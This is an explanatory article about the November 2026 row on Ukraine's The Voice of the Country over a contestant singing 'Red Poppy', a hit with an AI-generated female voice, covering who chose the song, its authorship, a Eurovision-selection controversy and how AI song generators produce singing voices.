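# The dispute over the AI-voiced song "Red Poppy" on Ukraine's The Voice of the Country

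## What happened on the show, and who chose the song?

On 22 November 2026 the Ukrainian television channel 1+1 broadcast an audition in which Oksana Petrova, a 47-year-old singing teacher from Kharkiv, performed the pop song "Red Poppy" ("Chervonyi mak"). She failed the audition. Two of the show's four coaches, Artem Pivovarov and Tina Karol, then objected that artificial intelligence had made the song, while a third, Natalia Mogilevskaya, praised Petrova for singing it. The dispute grew to include claims about bans abroad, what Ukrainians listen to and whether a human can sing such a song at all. Within days it also included the question of whether Petrova had chosen the song herself.

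The Voice of the Country (*Holos krainy*) is the Ukrainian edition of The Voice, a Dutch singing contest that broadcasters in many countries make under licence. 1+1 shows it on Sunday evenings, and Netflix carries it for subscribers in Ukraine. Season 14 was the first since 2023. The show has a record of launching careers, including those of contestants who did not win. *Вилетіли з "Голосу країни", але підкорили сцену*, an article on the news site 24 Kanal, names the singer of the group KAZKA and the solo artists KHAYAT and LAUD. No coach chose Vadym Yatsenko in 2018, but since June 2026 Yatsenko has led the Veryovka choir, one of Ukraine's national folk ensembles.

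Each season opens with blind auditions. The coaches sit with their backs to the stage while a contestant sings, and a coach who wants the singer presses a red button to turn the chair round. If several chairs turn, the singer chooses a coach. According to ТСН's *Голос країни-14*, Mariam Kazarian turned all four chairs in this season's first episode and chose the singer Dmytro Monatik. (ТСН, or TSN, is the news service of 1+1's own media group, so its reports on the show are not independent of the broadcaster.) Teams have a fixed number of places, and the auditions stop when the teams are full. Contestants who turn no chair still hear from the coaches, and Petrova's exchange with them took place at that point. The show once tried leaving the chairs facing away after a failed audition. Volodymyr Zavadiuk, then its creative producer, said in a 2018 interview, Telekritika's *Все, что нужно знать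 о новом сезоне «Голосу країни»*, that it dropped the idea because viewers want to feel for the contestants and contestants need to know what went wrong.

All four coaches are pop stars in Ukraine. Karol sang for the country at the Eurovision Song Contest in 2006, and Mogilevskaya has been famous since the 1990s. Pivovarov, a singer and songwriter, is from the Kharkiv region, like Petrova, and had already coached in the 2023 season. Monatik coached on the children's edition before joining the adult one. ТСН's *Их голоса мурашат* lists the singer KOLA and a vocalist from the duo Tember Blanche as former members of Monatik's team.

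Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or sound after training on large numbers of existing examples. An AI song is a song whose recording was made wholly or partly with generative AI. *Живий голос чи штучність*, 24 Kanal's December 2025 survey of the Ukrainian scene, describes musicians who first used such software for details no listener would notice, for lyrics and cover art, or to try a different vocal timbre on a demo. Later the software began to supply the beat, the melody and the voice. The rapper Marshroot is a real person, Mykhailo Tvortsov, who said he used a generated voice because he was a serving soldier. Transportna presented itself as a post-punk band, but 24 Kanal concluded that it was an AI project from its misplaced word stresses, the sound of its vocals and its refusal to play concerts.

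"Red Poppy" lies somewhere between these two. The original version, from May 2026, has a human male voice and an AI female voice. The singer Skylerr later recorded a version in which people sing all the parts. On the show, Petrova sang it herself and no AI voice was used, so the coaches were arguing about where the song came from.

### The audition

Obozrevatel's *Учасниця "Голосу" виступила з хітом від ШІ*, the fullest press account of the episode, describes Petrova as a teacher of children at a cultural institution in Kharkiv who likes cycling and is bringing up grandchildren. She had long wanted to try performing herself, and said she had become more confident in her abilities after 40. Before going on, she told the cameras that she wanted to find out what it is like "to be an artist, a singer", according to Styler's *Пивоваров посварився з Могилевською на "Голосі країни" через пісню,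 створену ШІ*.

Petrova sang second in the fifth episode, the last of the blind auditions, when two of the four coaches had already filled their teams. Karol had given away the last of twelve places a week earlier, as ТСН's *Голос країни-14* reported on 15 November. Monatik gave his last place to the episode's first singer, a programmer from Dnipro and father of five whose story made Monatik cry. The reports that no coach turned for Petrova are correct, but only Pivovarov and Mogilevskaya could have.

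The running order in ТСН's *Голос країни-14*, a summary of the whole episode, implies that Petrova was the first of fifteen singers competing for six places, three each with Pivovarov and Mogilevskaya. Nine of the fifteen went home, including a woman who had studied music in Vienna and sang Adele's "Turning Tables", and a university lecturer who sang a Savage Garden hit. Zoia Skochko, who got through, recalled in 1+1's *«Я в шоці!»* (2026) that the contestants were on set from seven in the morning until six in the evening, while word spread that places were running out and that some of them might not sing at all.

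Viewers saw an edited recording. 1+1 had started filming the blind auditions by 24 September, according to its *Тепла атмосфера і вражаючі голоси* (2026), a month before the season's first episode. The press accounts are based on the broadcast and agree on what each coach said, but not always on the order.

Pivovarov commented briefly on the singing, saying that Petrova had good potential but that in places her emotion ran ahead of her vocal ability. Most of the comments were about the song. Pivovarov began by saying that she might not want to hear this and that it was one Kharkiv native speaking to another. Pivovarov then asked, in a question every outlet quoted, whether among all the beautiful Ukrainian songs, and all the songs in the world, she had really found none that suited her and that a person had created. Pivovarov added that Ukraine has many talented authors and urged her to look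 at their work.

Mogilevskaya took Petrova's side at once. She asked how old Petrova was and, on hearing 47, called it "cool" that she had come out on that stage with something so current. "A person is singing an artificial intelligence song. She's modern!" Pivovarov asked what was cool about it, addressing Mogilevskaya by her patronymic, Oleksiivna, which can be respectful or teasing in Ukrainian. Mogilevskaya answered that this music was in fashion and nobody could do anything about it. Pivovarov replied that it should not be tolerated and had nothing to do with being modern, and at some point got up from the chair. To support this view, Pivovarov said that Austria had banned AI music from streaming platforms and that Ukraine led the world in listening to it, with a 33 percent share. Both statements appear in 1+1's *PIVOVAROV виступив проти ШІ-музики на Голосі країни-14* (2026), the channel's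 preview of the episode.

Karol said the problem was larger than music because people also use AI to invent bloggers who pose as soldiers and spread disinformation. In a country at war, that is a more serious complaint than any about a pop song, but it has little to do with Petrova's choice. Karol was friendlier in her advice to Petrova, calling her a beautiful woman and telling her to "sing what a person writes", especially since Ukraine has so many authors. ТСН's *Пивоваров розлютився через виконану учасницею "Голосу-14" пісню та посварився з Могилевською* quotes Karol's technical explanation for the failed audition. Speaking as a singer, she said Petrova had not managed the song because nobody had made it for a human to sing.

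Monatik told a story about his father-in-law instead of taking a side. The man had been listening to AI songs with great enthusiasm, without knowing where they came from. This surprised Monatik, but his father-in-law "simply liked" the music. No one else that evening talked about an ordinary listener. Either side could cite the story, one for his enjoyment of the songs and the other for his not knowing what they were.

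Mogilevskaya then asked Petrova why she had chosen "Red Poppy". Petrova said she had wanted something unusual and energetic, and had known that AI had a part in it. Mogilevskaya told her that she had unknowingly touched a sore subject and had probably chosen the song with her heart, and thanked her for trying to bring such music to life with her own voice. Monatik proposed a round of applause for the same reason. The coaches thanked Petrova and she left on good terms with all of them, a detail often missing from headlines about a furious row.

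There is little evidence that Petrova failed the audition because the song came from software. Mogilevskaya liked the choice of song and had three places to fill but still did not press the button, so disapproval of AI cannot have held her back. Eight other singers failed in the same episode, several of them with songs that people certainly wrote. It is less clear whether the song's origin influenced Pivovarov. The song had been a number one hit in the summer, so Pivovarov may well have recognised it within a few bars and lost interest. But Pivovarov's criticism of her singing was specific and separate from the complaint about the song, though nobody asked whether she would have got through with a different one.

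Karol's explanation is the only one that connects the two verdicts, since she said the song kept Petrova from showing her voice. But Karol's team was full, so she had no vote and was explaining a decision that two other people had made. Song choice can help a contestant. 24 Канал's *Її уроки вокалу дивляться мільйони* recounts that another singing teacher, Olena Ukrainets, turned three chairs earlier in the season with a song by Mogilevskaya and the band Skriabin, and that Mogilevskaya came up on stage to sing it with her. The comparison is limited, though, because Ukrainets is a different singer and Karol still had room on her team at the time.

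### Who chose "Red Poppy"?

On air, Petrova appeared to have chosen the song herself. Mogilevskaya asked why she had chosen it, and Petrova gave a reason. Styler reports that she deliberately chose an unusual song. Before the broadcast, on 20 November, 1+1 wrote that a singing teacher from Kharkiv "chose" a well-known AI hit. KP.UA's *Судді на "Голосі країни"* repeated this three days later, citing the channel's press service. Both of these reports therefore come from the channel, which has the most reason to attribute the decision to the contestant.

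On 25 November Petrova's daughter Yelyzaveta gave a different account on Threads. She wrote that the show's producers had picked the song for the blind audition and that her mother did not deserve the abuse she was getting. She asked whether people "really still believe" television, and said she was proud of her mother for going on stage and enduring what followed. When another user objected that the criticism was aimed at the spread of AI in music, not at the singer, Yelyzaveta answered that viewers were still blaming her mother for the choice and even calling her a bad teacher. 24 Канал, which reported the posts, printed no comment from the producers, Pivovarov or Petrova.

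Neither account is strong. Petrova was there, but no one has said that her daughter was. However, Petrova was speaking on stage, in front of the judges, for a programme that someone else would edit. A contestant who had been handed a song would find it hard to say so in that position. Her daughter was not under that pressure, but she was defending her mother during an online pile-on, and she did not say how the producers chose the song or whether her mother could have refused it.

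There is only indirect evidence of how the show normally assigns songs. In 2023 the musician Oleksandr Polozhynskyi attacked the show for its Russian content. The channel replied that at least 60 percent of the songs across all seasons had been Ukrainian, according to 24 Канал's *На 1+1 прокоментували слова Положинського про російський контент у "Голосі країни"*, which also mentions that music producers listen to the applications. Since the channel publicly defended the show's balance of languages, it presumably reviews the song list before filming starts, but this doesn't show that it assigns the songs. The practice may also have changed since then. Zavadiuk, who had been creative producer from 2013, left 1+1 at the end of 2025, according to KP.UA's *"1+1" анонсував новий сезон "Голосу країни". Хто буде продюсером замість Володимира Завадюка?*.

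The song's popularity does not show who chose it either. "Red Poppy" had topped Ukraine's weekly YouTube chart and the country's Apple Music top 100, according to *Партсобраниє*, an article on the news site Телеграф (Telegraf). A singer might have chosen it as an energetic song the whole audience would know, or a producer might have chosen it to give the coaches something to argue about. After filming, the channel used the argument to promote the episode, leading its preview two days before the broadcast with Pivovarov's stand against AI music. That is not evidence that the channel planned the argument.

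Mother and daughter could both be telling the truth. The producers might have suggested "Red Poppy", or offered a short list that included it, and Petrova might have liked the idea because the song was lively and unusual. This is a guess, but it fits what both of them said better than either of the simpler accounts does. Whoever chose the song, the producers at least allowed it, since they would have known what it was before it was recorded for a national television show.

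Whether it was fair to criticize Petrova on stage depends largely on which of these is true. If she chose freely, Pivovarov put the question to the right person. She is an adult and a professional, she knew how the song had been made, and coaches ordinarily comment on repertoire. The chairs turn after a failed audition so that singers can hear such comments. The harshest words, about not tolerating AI music, went to Mogilevskaya, who was well able to answer. One can still think it was tactless rather than unfair to respond to a first-time contestant's failed audition with a speech about a whole country's listening habits, for which she isn't responsible.

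If the producers chose the song, Pivovarov questioned the wrong person, and in a way that made it hard for Petrova to refer the question to them. She had to explain other people's decision, and the channel that employs them then used the scene to promote the episode. How much Pivovarov is to blame depends on what the coach knew. One commenter on Threads was sure that Pivovarov knew "perfectly well" that producers pick the songs. A coach in a second season probably has some idea of how the show works, but nobody has produced evidence that Pivovarov knew how Petrova came to sing this song. If Pivovarov did not know, the reproach was an honest mistake, and the producers, who could have corrected it, are more to blame than the coach. If Petrova accepted a suggestion from the producers, she shares responsibility for the choice, but Pivovarov's question was still better directed at them.

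None of these accounts gives any basis for the attacks on her as a teacher. She failed one audition, on a night when most of the singers failed, and that doesn't show how well she teaches children to sing.

### Viewers, and Olya Polyakova

Pivovarov also posted about the episode on Threads, and much of the public argument took place under that post. *Могилевська та Пивоваров посварилися на "Голосі країни"*, in the magazine Fokus (Фокус), reprints seven comments from Threads. Four side with Pivovarov or share the worry. One commenter calls AI music rock bottom even when it is a hit, and another dreads a future in which pressing a button cancels out years of study and practice. An editor picked the seven comments, so they illustrate the discussion but don't reliably show how opinion divided.

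The other three comments criticize Pivovarov. One is the comment about producers choosing the songs, whose writer thought the producers had simply used Petrova. Another asks why Pivovarov did not consider Skylerr, a living Ukrainian singer who had recorded "Red Poppy" with the group Kavabanga Depo Kolibri. The third alleges that the show itself uses AI to make its episode covers, which the writer said was visible to the naked eye, and that Pivovarov was therefore either applying a double standard or unaware of the practice. Fokus printed this viewer's allegation without checking it and without a response from the channel. If it is true, it embarrasses 1+1 more than Pivovarov, since coaches do not usually commission the artwork.

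The blogger Natella Kirs also blamed whoever admitted the song, rather than Petrova. Sharing a clip of the scene, she called it a crime against the development of Ukrainian music to let "Red Poppy" onto the country's main vocal show. The pop singer Olya Polyakova, who coached in season 12, replied under the post with one word, "Partsobraniie", the Russian for "party meeting" in Ukrainian spelling. Communist Party cells in the Soviet Union held such meetings, where members who had stepped out of line could be publicly reprimanded. Polyakova did not explain the remark. Телеграф took it as a comment on the coaches' dispute, and she most likely meant that the scene on stage was sanctimonious. She is not a neutral observer, since she uses generative AI in her own work, including the video for "All for Your Love".

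## How much of "Red Poppy" did AI make?

According to the credits in the Ukrainian press, a man wrote "Red Poppy", another man sings one of its two lead vocals (the main sung parts), and software supplied only the woman's voice. The coaches argued as though AI had made the whole song.

Wave RBC.UA's *ШІ-хіт на вершині Apple Music* credits Oleksandr Plisakin with the words and music and Dmytro Leliuk with the male vocals. Plisakin (Kavabanga) and Leliuk (Kolibri) belong to Kavabanga Depo Kolibri, a Ukrainian group whose name combines its members' stage names. The female singer, Zlata Ko, is not a real person. AI generated her voice, and Apple Music lists her beside Kolibri as it would any guest vocalist.

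The same credits appear in *Итоги 2026 года у Apple Music*, an article on the site Bigmir, and in a report that Телеграф published in September, two months before the quarrel on the show. These two reports and Wave RBC.UA's may all come from a single source, though. Wave RBC.UA took its information from another outlet, The Bridge Media, and the other two give no source. None of the three quotes Plisakin or Leliuk, reproduces the official credits or names the software. The September date makes the credits somewhat more credible, since there was less reason to play down AI's share then than in November.

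Other press coverage has been careless about this. Телеграф credited Plisakin in September, but in November it said artificial intelligence had created Petrova's song. 24 Канал calls it a generated song in the same article that reports that real people wrote the words and music. Anyone who followed "Red Poppy" mainly through headlines would have come to the same belief as Pivovarov.

### What nobody has documented

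The biggest unknown is how the accompaniment was made. The published credits don't cover the instruments on the original version, so people may have played them, a producer may have programmed them, or software may have generated them. Generated voices often come with generated backing, because services such as Suno and Udio can produce complete tracks. But a producer can also add a synthetic voice to music that was played or programmed without generative AI. If software generated the instruments too, then most of what a listener hears on the original is synthetic, even if a person wrote the whole melody. How the instruments were made could also determine which of the record industry's two proposed labels, "AI-generated" or "AI-assisted", would fit the original.

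It is also unclear how much AI contributed to the writing, because a songwriting credit names a person but doesn't describe how that person worked. Plisakin may have written the song without help from software, asked a program for melodies and kept the best one, or typed in finished lyrics and let the program compose the tune. The press credits could look the same in all three cases, and in the last one Pivovarov would have been at least partly right.

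The most direct testimony comes from Skylerr, who sang the later version. She wrote on Threads in November that she knew for certain that people wrote the song and artificial intelligence performed it. UA.News' *Singer Skylerr was caught up in a scandal at the national selection* carries her statement at length. She had worked with the writers by then and could have asked them, though she also had a place in a contest to protect. She did not invent the claim to get out of trouble, because she had already told a concert audience in September that Kavabanga Depo Kolibri wrote the song.

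However, her account is less precise than the published credits. She credits the group rather than Plisakin alone, and "performed by artificial intelligence" leaves out Leliuk, who sang on the original according to every outlet that gives detailed credits. She was probably using shorthand. If she meant it literally, AI performed more than one voice, most likely the instruments as well.

On this evidence, a person probably wrote the song, and software almost certainly produced the female vocal. It is unclear how the backing was made.

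### From May to the top of Apple's list

The original version came out in May 2026. In the week of 11–17 August it was first in YouTube's Ukrainian music chart, and it also topped Apple Music's top 100 for the country, according to Obozrevatel. KP.UA's *Skylerr, яка переспівала “Червоний мак”, на Нацвідборі обіцяє не співати ШІ-пісні* gives a figure of 49 million YouTube views by 25 November, an average of more than seven million a month. KP.UA does not break the figure down by country, and one person can account for many views.

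Apple Music then placed the song first of 100 in its list for Ukraine for 2026, ahead of "Enkarapista" by DREVO and "Take Me There" by DA TI. According to *Итоги 2026 года у Apple Music*, the ranking counts plays, radio play, how often people looked up the lyrics, and searches in Shazam, an app that identifies a song from a few seconds of sound. First place therefore partly reflects how often people heard the song on the radio or looked it up, as well as how often they played it.

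The evidence for the song's success comes from YouTube and Apple Music. No outlet that reported its chart positions gave one for Spotify, so it is unclear whether the song did as well there.

Apple's list names Kolibri and Zlata Ko, so the version with the generated voice took first place. That version had a head start of at least three months, including the whole summer, and the song had already topped the charts by the time people could stream the Skylerr version. The ranking therefore doesn't show that listeners preferred the synthetic singer to a human one.

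### The version with Skylerr

Skylerr became widely known when her song "Vechornytsi" spread on TikTok. Her real first name is Valeriia. News reports disagree on her surname because some still use Kudriavets, her name before she married the lawyer Yevhen Pronin. The couple announced the marriage on 1 November 2026, and she then changed her name on social media to Pronina, according to UA.News' *Співачка Skylerr вийшла заміж за колишнього очільника Федерації легкої атлетики*.

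She announced the new version at one of her own concerts in September, sang a first fragment of it there, and posted a video on Instagram afterwards. She told the audience that "Red Poppy" would now be part of all her concerts and would have the "face" of real performers. The studio recording followed, in September according to Bigmir and at an unspecified time after the concert according to 24 Канал. It was out by 7 October, when an online station listed the single (Радіо Вільної України's *SKYLERR, kavabanga Depo kolibri* (2026)).

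Accounts differ on how much the musicians replaced. In September, Телеграф described the plan as replacing one voice, the software's, with Skylerr's. But her own Instagram post promised live music, live performance and choirs, with no artificial intelligence. In November she wrote that she and the group had "brought to life" all the instruments, the arrangement, the choirs and the vocals.

That list doesn't show which parts of the original AI made, because it includes all the vocals, and Leliuk's vocal was human to begin with. Musicians who want a song for their concerts often re-record all of it, however the first recording was made. Her list would fit an original with AI-generated instruments as well as one with hand-programmed beats.

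| Part | Original version | Skylerr version |
|---|---|---|
| Words and melody | Oleksandr Plisakin; any help from AI unknown | The same song |
| Male voice | Dmytro Leliuk | Human; unclear whether Leliuk recorded it again |
| Female voice | Software, under the name Zlata Ko | Skylerr |
| Instruments and arrangement | Unknown | People, according to Skylerr |
| Choirs and backing vocals | Unknown | People, according to Skylerr |

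### The row over the Eurovision selection

The cover caused Skylerr trouble within days of the broadcast of Petrova's audition. Ukraine's public broadcaster, Suspilne, picks the country's Eurovision entry through a national contest, whose music producer for 2027 is the musician Dmytro Shurov (Pianoboy). Главред's *Український національний відбір на "Євробачення-2027" здивує новими іменами* (2026) reports that the organisers received 217 applications from 201 artists. At Shurov's suggestion, they expanded the longlist from 12 places to 18, and Skylerr made the list. 24 Канал reports that she had been in the final once before, in 2024, and had tried to withdraw after the voting app failed.

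By 25 November people on Threads were objecting to her inclusion. A user called vasyl.fedchyk asked what message Pianoboy was sending to society and the industry by taking a singer who covers "AI slop" to Eurovision, although she was only on the longlist. The message, in this user's view, was that it is fine to normalise AI music and bad taste as long as you are riding the hype, and that taxpayers' money would now push this further. Her fans replied that she had written many songs herself and that critics should look at all of her work.

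Skylerr's reply, which Fokus printed in the original Ukrainian, first said that her contest song had nothing to do with artificial intelligence and that she had composed it with well-known songwriters. But vasyl.fedchyk's complaint was about the cover. She wrote that she had not bought the rights to that song, and that one experiment did not mean she would sing AI songs from now on. She also said that AI had not replaced an artist here, and that artists had brought to life something that people created and software sang.

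This is a fair description, since she took a vocal part generated by a program and sang it herself. But she also called "Red Poppy" a very successful case for Ukrainian show business, and a critic could agree and be more worried because of it. Other groups could release a song with a synthetic singer and bring in a real one only if the song catches on. Events happened in that order with "Red Poppy", though there is no evidence that Kavabanga Depo Kolibri planned it that way.

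Critics then objected that the group still releases songs in Russian and performs them at concerts. In a country that Russia has invaded, many people regard this as worse than using a generated voice. The subject was already sensitive because Obozrevatel had reported that performers from Russia held seven of the top ten places in a Ukrainian chart at the start of autumn. Neither UA.News nor Fokus quotes a reply from Skylerr to this criticism. The complaint doesn't affect the question of who wrote "Red Poppy", and the group was not the act on the longlist. But it complicates Pivovarov's appeal to sing songs by Ukrainian authors, because Plisakin is one, and some of the people who dislike AI music would not want his group promoted either.

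UNN's *Eurovision 2027* (2026) lists the main conditions of entry, which do not mention AI. A song may last no more than three minutes, must be original, "created without using other works", and must not have been published or performed in public before. Artists may submit demos. The clause about other works reads most naturally as a bar on covers and samples, though one could stretch it to cover software that learned from other people's recordings. The organisers don't seem to apply it to AI. Shurov spoke openly of finding AI in the demos, arrangements and backing vocals that artists had submitted, and added that the songs by real musicians stood out. Obozrevatel notes that longlisted artists must also confirm that they hold rights in their contest song. All of these conditions apply to the song an artist enters, so a past cover could not have disqualified Skylerr. "Red Poppy" itself was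 not eligible, because the group had already released it.

Eurovision's organisers have also revised their rules for 2027, but the main changes in Eurovisionworld's *EBU updates rules for Eurovision 2027* (2026) concern hosting, live vocals and the minimum age of artists. National broadcasters can be stricter. Spain's public broadcaster, RTVE, requires entries for its song contest Benidorm Fest 2027 to be human-created and does not permit the use of AI (Eurovision Ireland, 2026). The original "Red Poppy" would fail that test. The Skylerr version might pass if Plisakin wrote the song unaided, but RTVE would have to rely on Plisakin's own account.

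### Did Petrova sing something no person had created?

Pivovarov and Karol both urged Petrova to choose songs that people write. If the published credits are right, she had just done so, because Plisakin, the kind of Ukrainian author both coaches were recommending, wrote "Red Poppy".

Part of the confusion comes from the word "song", which can mean either a composition (the melody and words, which anyone can sing) or a recording of one performance of it. The two carry separate rights. The recording that made "Red Poppy" famous certainly has an AI-generated voice. Contestants on The Voice of the Country use only the composition and sing it themselves. The coaches' complaint was accurate about part of the recording, but they made it to someone who was performing the composition.

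The coaches could still turn out to be right. If Plisakin let a program compose the tune, then Petrova sang a melody that no person had written. But nobody has produced evidence of this, and the coaches offered none on air. They may have assumed, as much of the press did, that a song with a generated singer must be entirely generated.

No one has reported which recording Petrova learned the song from. Obozrevatel mentions both without connecting her to either. The original seems more likely, because 1+1 was filming the blind auditions by 24 September, the month in which Skylerr was still announcing her version, and Petrova said on stage that she had known of AI's part in the song. This is not conclusive, since filming may have continued into October and someone who had learned the later version could also have known the song's history. She cannot have copied either recording closely, because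 the song has a male and a female part and she was alone on stage. Which recording she learned from is relevant to Karol's claim that the song was never meant for a human singer, because a person who learns a song from a synthetic voice may pick up phrasing that no human singer had tried first.

Even if software made only the female voice, part of the coaches' objection still holds. In May the group gave a woman's part to a program, although a woman could have sung it, as Skylerr showed a few months later. Skylerr can fairly say that AI did not replace her, but she was already well known and joined when the song was already a hit. If anyone lost out, it was a singer the group might have hired in the spring. Without the software, though, there might have been no female part, or no release at all. Either way, Plisakin and Leliuk made the decision the coaches object to, and Petrova had no say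 in it.

Pivovarov's remark that AI music should not be tolerated does not depend on the mistake about authorship. One could argue that a national vocal contest should not honour a hit that owes its success to a synthetic singer, whoever wrote the tune. The blogger Natella Kirs took much the same view of the broadcast, as vasyl.fedchyk did of the Eurovision longlist. But a live performance by a person is the one use of "Red Poppy" that removes the software. Keeping the song off the stage would have deprived Plisakin of a performance and left Zlata Ko's recording in the charts. On the other hand, the argument on prime-time television must have led some viewers to look for the original, and Petrova's audition may have increased its plays overall.

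## How does software make a singing voice, and can a person sing the result?

Karol blamed Petrova's failed audition on the song, saying it wasn't made for a human to sing. Obozrevatel paraphrased her as saying that the melody took no account of the human voice. If the paraphrase is accurate, her claim was about notes and breaths, and could be checked. A song generator has no lungs or vocal cords, so it could produce a part that nobody can sing, but it is trained on recordings of people singing, which should keep most of its output within human limits.

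### From a recording to codes and back

A digital recording stores each second of sound as tens of thousands of numbers. That is too many to predict one by one for a whole song, so most current systems compress the recording first. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) describes the usual design, in which an encoder shortens the recording to a compact sequence, a decoder turns such sequences back into sound, and a separate model learns to produce new ones.

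YuE, an open system released in January 2025, is a useful example because its makers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the research group M-A-P documented every stage in *YuE* (2025). Its encoder cuts each second of audio into 50 slices and describes each slice with eight codes, each the number of an entry in a list of 1,024 learned patterns. The first code identifies the entry closest to the slice, and each later code identifies the entry closest to what the earlier codes missed. The first code alone captures much of the melody and the words, and the others add detail.

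A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, then writes new codes based on the lyrics and tags such as genre, mood and type of voice. It assigns a probability to every possible next code, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The YuE paper reports that a single code could not represent a singer and a band at once, because loud backing blurred the words, most of all in metal. YuE therefore writes two codes for each slice, one for the voice and one for the accompaniment. A smaller model fills in the remaining detail, and the decoder produces the audio.

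YuE generates a melody through thousands of choices, each covering a fiftieth of a second of sound, and never produces a written tune. No step checks whether a singer can reach the highest note.

Other systems refine a whole song at once instead of generating it from start to finish. DiffRhythm, also from 2025, starts with random noise and removes it in steps. During training, developers add noise to compressed recordings, and the model learns to estimate what to remove. It generates a full song in seconds, and Modrzejewski and colleagues list its maximum length as 4 minutes 45 seconds. *ACE-Step 1.5* (Gong, Song and colleagues, 2026) cuts the number of steps from 50 to eight, so a four-minute song takes about one second on a data-centre processor. The system also runs on a home computer with less than 4 GB of graphics memory.

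Several newer systems plan a song before generating any audio. In ACE-Step 1.5, a language model first writes the tempo, key, length and structure, and a second model turns this plan into audio. The system in Alibaba's *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026) can also plan the vocal melody, at about six pitches per second, which is too coarse to capture vibrato and ornaments. According to *Open-Qwen-Music* (2026), which describes an open framework built on the same design, the plan stores each pitch as a distance from the song's median pitch, so it sets the distance between the melody's lowest and highest notes but not how high the melody is overall.

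YuE2, released in September 2026, first writes a score, then generates a sequence of music codes, and then produces the sound (*Music Circuit*, 2026). The score gives the melody, chords, key and tempo in a text notation that musicians can read and edit. In tests reported in *YuE2* (2026), experts preferred songs made with a score in 49.3 percent of judgments and songs the same model made without one in 34.6 percent, and the rest were ties. A composer using such a system could find the highest note in the score and lower it before anyone had to sing it.

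Commercial services disclose much less. Suno and Udio have published no technical reports, according to Modrzejewski and colleagues, who checked papers and official product pages. Suno says users of its version 6, from September 2026, can supply lyrics, a style description, and reference audio, images or video, and can edit the result and work on its separate parts. It does not disclose the model's design or training data. Expert listeners rated the best of eight attempts by YuE2 about level with Suno's version 5, so published methods can now match at least one recent commercial model, but this doesn't show that Suno uses the same methods.

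### Three ways to get an AI voice

The best-known way to make a singing voice with software is to generate a whole song from a prompt. The user types a description and perhaps some lyrics, and the program produces the tune, vocals and backing music.

A musician who already has a tune can use software just to sing it. YuE2 accepts a score, and the Qwen system can extract the melody from an existing recording and sing it in a different style and voice. *YingMusic-Singer* (2026) describes a model that takes a sung clip for the melody, changed lyrics and a sample of the voice to imitate. The user does not have to match the words to the notes by hand.

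With voice conversion, a person sings the part, and the software keeps the melody and words but replaces the timbre, the quality that lets a listener tell two voices apart when they sing the same note. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *YingMusic-SVC*, found that earlier systems often broke down on real songs because backing harmonies interfered and the software misjudged the pitch. *HQ-SVC* (2025) points out that timbre and pitch range are closely linked, so a convincing conversion has to place the notes where the new voice would normally sing. A part that a man records for conversion into a woman's voice may need to be raised in pitch.

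Nobody has reported which of these methods produced Zlata Ko's voice, but the method matters for Karol's claim. If the group used voice conversion, a person sang every phrase before the software changed the voice. If software performed a melody that Plisakin supplied, a person chose the notes, but perhaps nobody sang them. Software chose both the notes and the phrasing only if a program generated the whole song from a prompt, which is the case Karol seems to have had in mind.

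Plisakin's songwriting credit fits voice conversion or a supplied melody better than a prompt, but it doesn't settle how the group made this recording.

### What makes a melody singable

The most obvious limit is range, the distance between a melody's lowest and highest notes. Musicians measure it in semitones. A semitone is the step from one piano key to the next, black or white, and twelve of them make an octave. Every singer's comfortable range is narrower than the full range he or she can produce.

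The range where most of a melody's notes lie, which singers call the tessitura, can matter more to a singer than the highest and lowest notes. A melody that touches a high note once is much easier to sing than one that stays just below that note for a whole chorus.

Singers also need to breathe, so a long phrase without a rest is tiring, especially if it is loud or ends on a high held note. Large leaps are harder to hit accurately than steps between neighbouring notes. Fast syllables are hard work for the tongue and lips, especially where several consonants come together, and they leave less time to breathe. These demands add up, so a singer who can easily make a leap at the start of a long phrase may miss it at the end.

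An example with invented numbers shows what a change of key can do. Suppose the woman's part in a duet spans 15 semitones, from A3, the A below middle C, to C5, an octave above middle C. The man's part, moved up an octave so that a woman can sing it, spans 16 semitones, from middle C to E5. The singer's comfortable range is 17 semitones, from G3 to C5.

The woman's part fits her voice as it stands, but she would need to cover A3 to E5 to sing both parts of the duet, which is 19 semitones, two more than her range.

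| Change of key | Lowest note | Highest note | Outside her comfortable range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A3 | E5 | 4 semitones at the top |
| Down 2 semitones | G3 | D5 | 2 at the top |
| Down 3 semitones | F♯3 | C♯5 | 1 at the bottom, 1 at the top |
| Down 4 semitones | F3 | C5 | 2 at the bottom |

Lowering the key brings the highest notes within her range but pushes the lowest ones out of it, and no key puts every note within reach. One would if the two parts together spanned 17 semitones or fewer. A lower key would also ease a chorus that stays too high for too long, but it would not shorten a phrase, narrow a leap or slow down the words. Those require changes to the music, such as adding a rest, cutting a word, slowing the tempo or moving a few notes to another octave.

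### Do generated vocals break these limits?

Some evidence suggests that generated songs have wide vocal ranges. YuE's makers measured the vocal range of each song from five systems, using pitch-tracking software and checking the results by hand. The median for YuE was about 27 semitones, more than two octaves, and the median for Suno's version 4 was slightly lower. Two other commercial systems, Hailuo and Tiangong, had medians of around 20. Some trained singers can cover 27 semitones, but most people would find it uncomfortable.

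Earlier designers were more cautious about pitch. *Song From PI* (2016) describes a program that sang stories about photographs. Its designers kept the virtual singer between E3 and G4, only 15 semitones, because they had found that range to be natural. *Score and Lyrics-Free Singing Voice Generation* (2019) used a much looser limit, discarding pitches outside 73 to 988 hertz. That range is nearly four octaves, which covers both low men's voices and high women's voices but is far more than a typical singer can manage.

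Developers now tend to count a wide range as a merit. *Via Score to Performance* (2025) presents a range as wide as Suno's as a sign of expressiveness. In *YuE*, range correlated with listeners' ratings of musicality at about 0.86, more strongly than any other automatic measure. The comparison covered only five systems, so those with wide ranges may have been rated higher for other strengths. But 11 of the 25 song systems from 2025 and 2026 that Modrzejewski and colleagues list were trained further using preferences or rewards. If the listeners who supplied those preferences like wide vocal parts, such training could favour melodies that are pleasant to hear but hard to sing.

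These figures are limited evidence about "Red Poppy". The YuE paper compared AI systems with one another and not with human recordings, so a median of 27 semitones does not show that generated songs have a wider pitch range than human ones. A figure for a whole song can also include backing vocals, improvised high notes or a second singer, which one person would not have to cover alone. *MMGenre* (2026) extracted the notes from singing generated with Suno and found that pitch range differed systematically between genres, so an average over many styles is a poor guide to a single pop song.

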